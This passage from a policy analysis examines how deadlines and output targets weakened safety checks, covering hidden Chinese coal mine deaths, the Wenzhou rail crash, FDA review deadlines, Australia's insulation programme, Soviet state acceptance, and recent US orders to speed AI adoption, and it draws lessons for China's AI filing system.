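Injuries and economic losses can also put an accident into a higher class. In 25 of the 27 cases with an understated death toll, the false figure put the accident exactly one class lower. In 2013, for example, an explosion at the state-owned Babao mine killed 36 workers, but the original report gave 29. In 2017, a gas explosion in Hunan killed 10 people, but the report gave 9. A county that lies about deaths avoids a bad statistic and keeps a more senior government from investigating the accident.

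Local officials were involved in about 17% of the cases, but in four of the five that killed 30 or more people. Yang and colleagues also found that owners typically paid victims' families two to three times the official compensation. After three miners died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan, and the families agreed to say the men had died of a stomach disease. Each family got 1 million yuan at once and was to get the rest in two payments if the secret was kept for five months.

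About two-thirds of the cover-ups took place at mines that held all six required licences, which shows that an owner who has passed every check on paper may still hide accidents. Licensed mines weren't necessarily more likely to conceal accidents, since there may have been more of them. The penalties were often mild. Among 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company in 84% but closed or suspended the mine in only 11%.

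The collection can't show how common concealment was, because it contains only the cases that were discovered. In 2006, the authorities uncovered 89 concealed accidents that had killed 204 people. That is equal to roughly 6% of the known death toll from Chinese coal mine accidents the next year, which was at least 3,598 according to Jia and Nie. The number of deaths that stayed hidden could be much larger.

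### Why the fall in coal deaths is probably real

According to official figures, the coal mine death rate fell 98%, from 3.85 per million tons in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019, while output grew by more than 5% a year. Yang and colleagues use their cases to question this success, and they are right to distrust the exact numbers. But concealment could explain a fall that large only if almost all deaths went unreported.

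If mines had reported every death in 2001 and hidden half of them in 2019, the true death rate would still have fallen by 96%. If they had hidden nine out of ten in 2019, it would have fallen by 79%. The rate would have stayed the same only if they had hidden 47 of every 48 deaths, each of which a family and workmates would have known about. Mines were also hiding deaths in the early 2000s, so the true improvement may be closer to the official one than in these examples.

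The cause of the improvement is less certain. In *Death versus GDP!* (China Quarterly, 2012), Chan and Gao credit the death ceilings, which they call fatality indicators. They argue that the system moved local officials away from a single-minded pursuit of growth, and they cite the decline in deaths as evidence that it worked. They also connect the system with more dishonest reporting and with fluctuations in the number of very serious accidents. Their case that the ceilings reduced deaths is plausible, but the government made other changes to the coal industry in the same years, so the decline after 2004 doesn't show how much the ceilings contributed.

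Closing small mines probably explains much of the fall in the death rate. Township and village mines produced about 35% of China's coal in 2003 and reportedly had death rates almost ten times those of large state mines. If all the other mines had the lower rate, moving the small mines' entire output to them would have cut the national death rate by about three-quarters, from 3.85 to about 0.9. That is still more than ten times the official figure for 2019, so closures alone can't explain the whole fall, even on this generous assumption.

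The government also made coal companies set money aside for safety from 2004, and it changed who supervised the mines. The old Ministry of Coal Industry had been responsible for both raising output and keeping mines safe. The new safety regulator was not responsible for production, and the government raised it to the rank of a ministry in 2005. Its local branches still depended on local governments for money, so the separation of safety from production was incomplete.

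The best evidence that career incentives had an effect comes from Shi and Xi. Their *Race to Safety* studied 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011 and found that a city's deaths moved with those of neighbouring cities in the same province. They did not move with those of nearby cities across a provincial border, even though these might share the same geology and coal market. City leaders compete for promotion with others in their own province, so we would expect this pattern if leaders felt pressure to keep up when rivals improved.

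The link was also stronger as a national Party congress approached, and after 2005, when the central government toughened the penalties for negligence. To check whether leaders were competing to hide deaths, Shi and Xi looked at the fourth quarter, when manipulation should be worst, and at each city's distance from the provincial capital. They found no sign in either test that false reporting was driving the result, although they accept that some went on.

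None of this research covers the period after 2021, when China pushed coal output up again. That period would be a good test of whether the improvement lasted. Deaths per ton would be a better measure than total deaths, which could rise with output even if each mine were as safe as before. A rise in deaths per ton would be more worrying, especially if it were concentrated where officials faced the greatest demand for coal.

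### Companies with friends in government

Safety targets may help most where inspectors would otherwise be reluctant to act. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if a top executive had held a high government post. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. The pattern also held within the same company as connected executives came and went.

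Inspectors seem to have been lenient with connected companies until they had a fatal accident. Connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than other companies in years without deaths, but the same rate in years with a fatal accident. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, their share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to other companies', perhaps because investors expected them to lose their protection.

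In provinces with "no safety, no promotion" rules, the gap in deaths between connected and unconnected companies was smaller. An inspector who might lose a promotion over a fatal accident has a reason to enforce safety rules even when that annoys a powerful executive. The provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, so this isn't proof that the rules narrowed the gap, but the result held after controlling for differences between companies and for each province's changes over time.

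After the rules came in, connected companies also paid fewer pollution fines. Fisman and Wang suggest that these companies may have lost lenient treatment on safety but gained it on pollution. If so, officials shifted their leniency to a harm that didn't affect their careers, much as the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts.

### The Wenzhou collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Four coaches fell from a viaduct. About 1,630 people were on the two trains, according to figures in Beijing Review (2011), and 40 died.

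Signals on a railway like this depend on track circuits, which use an electric current in the rails to detect whether a train is on a section of line. If there is one, the signal behind it should be red. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the official investigation, a fuse failed in an LKD2-T1 signal assembly. This seems to have disabled the detection, and a signal then wrongly showed green. A station technician had noticed three other faulty signals near Wenzhou but missed this one.

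Fuses often fail, so engineers normally design signals to turn red when something breaks. Here a single failure produced the most dangerous result possible. The cabinet blamed "serious design flaws and major safety risks" and a series of errors in buying the equipment, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The investigators also criticised the authorities' safety procedures and their response to the failure (Han, 2012). Better work by the designers, the buyers or the staff on duty might therefore have prevented the crash.

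The procurement errors in the Wenzhou case are consistent with both deadline pressure and corruption. China's high-speed railway was a prestige project that the government had built very quickly. But the authorities had also already dismissed Liu Zhijun, the railway minister who oversaw the expansion, over corruption charges, and he was among the 54 officials the investigation held responsible. Blaming a deadline in particular would require evidence that the ministry cut short a test or overlooked an objection in order to open the line on time.

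The government's reaction is clearer. After the Wenzhou crash, the railway ministry lowered train speeds, halted railway construction and recalled the flawed equipment, according to China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011). It also planned to cut investment by 15% in 2012, although its debts of 2.1 trillion yuan gave it another reason to cut. The State Council still called high-speed rail "the right path". After such a public failure, Chinese leaders were willing to slow a favourite programme for safety, at least for a while.

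Regulations required the investigators to report by 20 November, but they missed that date by more than a month. State media, which had been unusually sceptical throughout, criticised the delay.

### What carries over to AI filing

The lesson about who controls the inspectors probably applies best to AI. The coal evidence suggests that having provinces run the first tests of AI services is risky when they also want more local AI companies, even if nobody orders the testers to be lenient. It also strengthens the case for the CAC to do its own tests.

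The death ceilings suggest a way to check AI test scores for gaming. If the CAC collected the scores from companies' own tests, it could look for a cluster just above the 90% pass mark and a shortage just below it. Some clustering would occur without gaming, because companies retrain a model until it passes and then stop. But a large difference between a model's scores, such as 91% on its maker's questions and 80% on the CAC's, would need an explanation.

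Like a mining licence, a filing number can't show that a company behaves well after getting it. Mines with all the required papers still hid accidents. If China ever classifies AI incidents by the number of people harmed, it should expect many reports to fall just below each threshold.

Recalls work for only some AI systems. The railway ministry could find and remove every faulty signal assembly. The CAC can do something similar with a chatbot that runs on one company's servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

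The biggest difference from AI is that deaths can be counted. A coal mine owner who wants to hide a death has to deal with a body, a grieving family and a crew of witnesses, and many have failed to hide one. Harm from a badly reviewed AI service often goes unnoticed, so nobody has to hide it. For example, a resident who gives up on a benefit after a chatbot wrongly says they don't qualify may never learn of the mistake.

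Some AI will fall under the older system. If a gas-detection system in a coal mine misses a leak and miners die, the deaths should count against officials, so officials have a strong reason to make sure the system works before a mine relies on it. They have much less to fear from a hospital's language model that delays a cancer diagnosis, because the patient's death won't count as an accident.

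## What have deadlines and volume targets done to safety checks in other countries?

Deadlines and volume targets have weakened safety checks outside China too. American drug reviewers seem to have made worse decisions just before their deadlines, although faster review probably saved lives overall. Australia's government relaxed a training rule to insulate homes quickly, and four young installers died. Soviet factories found ways around new quality inspectors because they still had to meet their production plans. Since 2025, the US government has ordered its agencies to adopt AI quickly, and it lets some officials waive safety checks.

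### American drug reviews

In 1991 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, so patients could wait years for an effective medicine. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs to 10 months and kept the deadline for priority drugs at 6 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

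The FDA promised to meet the deadlines for 90% of applications, although no law required it to. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that by 2001 the average review took 19 months. The average can exceed the deadline because the FDA only has to reach a decision in time, and that decision may be to ask the company for more evidence.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined approval times for new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once review deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. In the original paper, their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

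That interval is very wide. If 3% of other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, the central estimate for deadline drugs would be about 15%, with an interval from 4% to 46%.

FDA staff objected that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's records didn't support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and published new estimates, but stood by their main finding. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result a lot.

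Later research mostly supports the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Downing and colleagues (2017), a separate team, followed 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of later safety events, such as serious new warnings. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. Speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since reviewers can finish an easy case quickly and safely. The danger is greater when a hard case is still open as the deadline approaches.

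This also suggests another explanation, that drugs near the deadline may be the doubtful ones. Comparing them with drugs the FDA approved after the deadline helps test this, because reviewers presumably found those difficult too. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the FDA had asked for new data on some of the late drugs, and those data may explain the difference between the two groups.

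Better evidence comes from deadlines unrelated to any particular drug. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of the month and before major holidays. Those drugs had more reports of serious harm. There is no clear reason for difficult drugs to be ready just before a holiday, so hurried reviews are the more likely cause. China's AI filings also peaked at the end of 2025, although a peak alone doesn't show that officials tested those services less carefully.

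Faster review still seems to have done more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs under the new system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety was no more than about 56,000 years. The loss estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the lowest estimate of the gain is still two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. Some of the gain came from the fees, which paid for more reviewers when the deadlines were introduced.

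### Australia's home insulation rush

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, Australia's government announced that it would insulate the ceilings of more than two million homes in about two and a half years. It wanted to create jobs quickly and save energy. The Home Insulation Program offered rebates to homeowners or installers. It cost A$2.7 billion, according to Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures*.

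Officials first planned to contract with experienced installation firms and to require every installer to have training in the work. Instead, the government decided to pay anyone who put themselves forward as an installer, and required only that a trained person supervise the job. The Canberra Times' *Risky business* blames time pressure directly for the loss of both safeguards. The department that ran the programme had little power within the government, and the prime minister's department overruled it.

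There were very few other checks. Crikey reported that South Australia was the only state or territory that licensed insulation installers. The others relied on general workplace safety law. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* argues that the government's choice of an easily claimed rebate left oversight to start-up companies instead of the public service. The companies earned money by insulating more homes, so they had little reason to slow down.

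Matthew Fuller, a 25-year-old installer, died on 14 October 2009. Three more installers, Rueben Barnes, Marcus Wilson and Mitchell Sweeney, died in the following months. Electric shocks killed three of the four, and heat exhaustion killed the other. Climate Control News also reports 224 house fires under the programme. The government ended it on 19 February 2010.

In 2014 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the barrister Ian Hanger, identified seven failings in the programme's design and execution. One was the decision to allow reflective foil, because a metal staple driven through the foil into a live cable can electrify the whole sheet. Hanger wrote that each death "would, and should, not have occurred" if the government had designed and run the programme properly, according to The Conversation's *Tragic accidents by design*. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *HIP Royal Commission* reports that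 he called it "grossly negligent" to encourage inexperienced young people to install conductive material where the wiring might be faulty.

Tony Abbott, whose government received the inquiry's report, had attacked his Labor opponents over the programme. But Crikey noted that the report also raised several awkward issues for Abbott's own side, so it doesn't look like a simple attack on Labor. Hanger's findings also rest on specific decisions, such as the change in the training rule.

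The programme's defenders dispute whether it made the work more dangerous. *HIP Royal Commission submission part 5*, published by Independent Australia, divides the four deaths by 1,108,151 installations to get 3.61 deaths per million installations. Using a rate is fair because the programme insulated far more homes than usual.

There is nothing reliable to compare the rate with. The submission counts 417 deaths among all tradespeople and labourers in the four years before the programme, but nobody knows how many of them were installing insulation. Four deaths are also too few to measure the risk precisely, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 per million.

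Even perfect records from earlier years might not have helped much. If companies had insulated 70,000 homes a year before the programme, a rate of 3.61 deaths per million homes would have meant about one death every four years on average, and more than a one in three chance of none in that time. Four years without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the old way of working was safer.

The evidence that the rush contributed to these deaths is stronger than the evidence that it raised the death rate. Investigators could trace the deaths to safeguards that the government had dropped or never set up, but they couldn't know how many installers would have died in a slower programme. The government could also have done a lot to improve safety without much delay. For example, it could have banned foil from the start, because installers had other materials to use.

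### Soviet inspectors against the plan

Soviet factories had their own quality inspectors, who worked for managers with production quotas to meet. In January 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, tried to fix this conflict of interest with a system called *gospriyemka*, or state acceptance. It placed inspectors who didn't answer to factory managers in about 1,500 enterprises, which were 3% of the country's industrial facilities but made a fifth of its industrial output.

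The fullest account comes from the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), a secret paper that the American intelligence agency based mainly on Soviet newspapers. At first, the inspectors were strict. In January and February the factories built up a backlog of rejected goods equal to 10 to 20% of their output, and industrial production fell below its level of a year earlier. Severe weather and transport problems also contributed. Over the first half of the year, total industrial output grew by 1.5%, but production of tractors, television sets and several other products fell:

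| Product | Planned change for 1987 | Actual change, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors | +2.0% | −5.5% |
| Television sets | +4.1% | −10.0% |
| Forging and pressing machines | +15.7% | −6.5% |
| Washing machines | +12.7% | +5.0% |

Factories withheld workers' bonuses when inspectors rejected their goods. Gorbachev acknowledged that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30% of their wages. Soviet newspapers reported at least five work stoppages, and employees at one plant refused to work after every truck scale they had made failed inspection.

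The inspectors did some good. According to one Soviet account, workers began to read technical documents that nobody had touched in ten years. Factories made or borrowed measuring equipment that they should have had already. Some inspectors helped managers trace faults to their source, and a few plants bought better machinery.

But the factories still had to meet their plans. One Soviet journalist explained that a manager could lose his job for missing the plan, while poor quality had brought a reprimand at worst. From March, after two months of heavy rejections, managers increasingly found ways around the inspectors:

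- A Latvian factory sent rejected bicycles and mopeds back to the workshop for repair, then shipped them straight to shops and counted them as output.
- The director of a machinery plant took used acceptance stamps and attached them to rejected goods.
- At four or more factories, managers called workers back after the inspectors had gone home and delivered what they made that night.
- One plant presented the same faulty scales to an inspector four times in a day, until the inspector passed them.

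Officials weakened some of the checks themselves. A Kazakh plant got a five-month reprieve from the new rules. Senior officials in Lithuania persuaded the State Committee for Standards, the inspectors' own agency, to allow "deviations" in motorcycles and bicycles. Another factory let a troubled workshop become independent, which put it outside the inspectors' authority.

Rejections fell by 20% in the second quarter. The CIA attributed the drop partly to better equipment and working methods, and partly to inspectors relaxing their standards, granting exemptions or taking bribes. It couldn't say how much each had contributed, or whether leaders in Moscow had quietly approved the looser inspections. Faster approvals in China's AI filings are hard to interpret for the same reason.

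The examples come from newspapers, so they can't show how common evasion was. Soviet leaders also wanted the press to expose managers who resisted the scheme. Still, the evidence comes from many regions and industries, and senior officials complained publicly about the same behaviour. In May, a Party secretary said that Ukrainian metal producers had shipped tens of thousands of tons of substandard goods without presenting them to the inspectors.

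A later account gives a more direct test of whether outside inspectors made a difference. V. Nikitin, who ran a standards centre near Moscow, described it in a May 1988 article translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988). He reported that when his staff graded shoes alongside a factory's own inspectors, the share of first-grade shoes dropped sharply. After his staff left, the factory again graded almost all its shoes as first-grade, though the shoes presumably hadn't improved. But this was only one factory, and Nikitin had an interest in showing that inspectors were useful.

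Nikitin also thought officials had put inspectors in the wrong places. State acceptance covered only a seventh of his region's output, yet it included one of the best fertiliser producers and not the shoe factory. His own centre monitored more than 300 enterprises. Earlier pressure on honest inspectors had left it short of professional skill, so it wasn't ready for the extra responsibility.

The government then expanded the scheme, with 727 more enterprises planned for January 1988. Nearly half of them supplied factories that already had inspectors, which made sense because a factory can't make good machines from bad parts. But results were still poor at the end of that year. According to the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Soviet Economy in 1988* (1989), the Soviet press reported that almost a quarter of the new machines supposed to meet world technological standards did not.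 Many of those failures probably came from old designs, which inspectors at the end of a production line could do little about.

### American orders to adopt AI

In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to use more AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed their slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules, according to the White House (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, set out the new policy in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

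OMB set deadlines rather than a target penetration rate like China's. It gave large agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, and all covered agencies 365 days to document safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit. Large agencies therefore had to plan how to spread AI about six months before they had to show that their riskiest uses met the minimum standard.

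The standard is fairly demanding. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review that assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. The agency must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

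OMB allows two main exceptions to its safeguards. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer approves them, though agencies should still follow the safeguards where practicable. OMB doesn't say how many people or months a pilot may involve. After a written risk assessment, the Chief AI Officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would make people less safe overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

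The second ground for a waiver could cover many situations. An agency that had promised to launch a benefits system by October might decide that another two months of testing was an unacceptable impediment. But the officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law and government policy allow. Outsiders can then check whether waivers become more common as deadlines approach.

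The Chief AI Officers who grant waivers are also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a White House fact sheet that recast them as "change agents and AI advocates". As in Sichuan's industry departments, the same person is therefore responsible for promoting AI, which is easy to measure, and for checking its safety, which is hard to measure.

The new rules differ less from the Biden administration's than the language about bureaucracy suggests. The earlier rules also had safeguards and a waiver procedure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* focuses on this continuity. But the new rules don't cover AI in national security systems, and the military went much further.

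On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the US administration calls the Department of War, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force. His memo (Department of War, 2026) required the department's AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release. It made the ability to meet this deadline a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. It also gave seven flagship projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

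Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to fast deployment. A Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and may waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. In a later speech about this work, he said "we are blowing up these barriers", referring to barriers to data, testing and contracts, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

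The civilian and military rules on waivers differ in several important ways:

| | Civilian agencies | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Who can grant a waiver | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The Barrier Removal Board |
| What they can waive | Safeguards for one particular high-impact system | Any requirement not set by statute |
| Grounds in the order | Greater risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical work | None specified |
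| Public record | A summary of each waiver | None required |

A 30-day deadline doesn't have to make testing worse. The department could ask AI companies for access to models before their release and prepare automated tests to run on each new version. Hegseth also wants offices to accept one another's security approvals, which could save much duplicate work. Slow updates carry risks too, because an old model can have security flaws that a new one fixes.

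But suppose that a full test of a new model takes six weeks, and testers can start only when the company releases it. The department would have to cut the test short, deploy the model before the test ends, or miss the deadline. Hegseth gave officials strong reasons not to miss it. They must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI in the flagship projects, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help the mission. In the unclassified memo, he didn't order a similar count of errors or accidents.

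Congress can protect a safety check by writing it into law, since the board can't waive a statute. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill required the department to develop AI governance frameworks and create teams to oversee and assess models. A law that requires a team leaves more room for shortcuts than one that requires a particular test before deployment.

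These orders give officials both the incentive and the means to weaken AI testing, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so. That evidence could come from the civilian agencies' published waivers and the results of their systems in use. It will be harder to find for the military, because the memo doesn't require the board to tell the public which tests it has waived.

### Who controlled the check, and who did the extra work

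| Case | Who controlled the check | Did its capacity grow with the work? |
|---|---|---|
| US drug reviews | The FDA, which also had to meet the deadlines | Yes, company fees paid for more reviewers |
| Australian insulation | Mostly the installation companies, with government audits | Not by enough to prevent widespread poor work |
| Soviet state acceptance | Inspectors from outside the factory | Yes, though many plants and suppliers had none |
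| US civilian AI | The agency using the AI | Agencies must provide "appropriate resources", with no set number of testers |
| US military AI | The department, whose board can waive its own rules | The memo orders faster hiring for AI jobs but sets no goal for testers |

Australia had the weakest arrangement on both counts. Its programme averaged about 3,000 homes a day over the year, so checking one in ten would have required 300 visits a day. The FDA had far more staff for its task and kept control of its decisions, which may be why its deadlines did limited damage and probably brought a net benefit. The comparison is rough because reviewing a drug is very different from inspecting a ceiling.

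The Soviet case shows that independence and extra staff aren't enough to protect inspection. Soviet inspectors had both, but the government didn't lower the factories' quotas to allow for rejected goods, so inspection was often compromised to meet them. The FDA's deadlines were more flexible, since the agency could miss one deadline in ten or ask a company for more evidence instead of approving a doubtful drug. Under OMB's rules, an agency that can't meet the safeguards has to stop using the AI unless it gets a waiver. Hegseth's board, by contrast, can remove the safeguard to keep the deployment on schedule.
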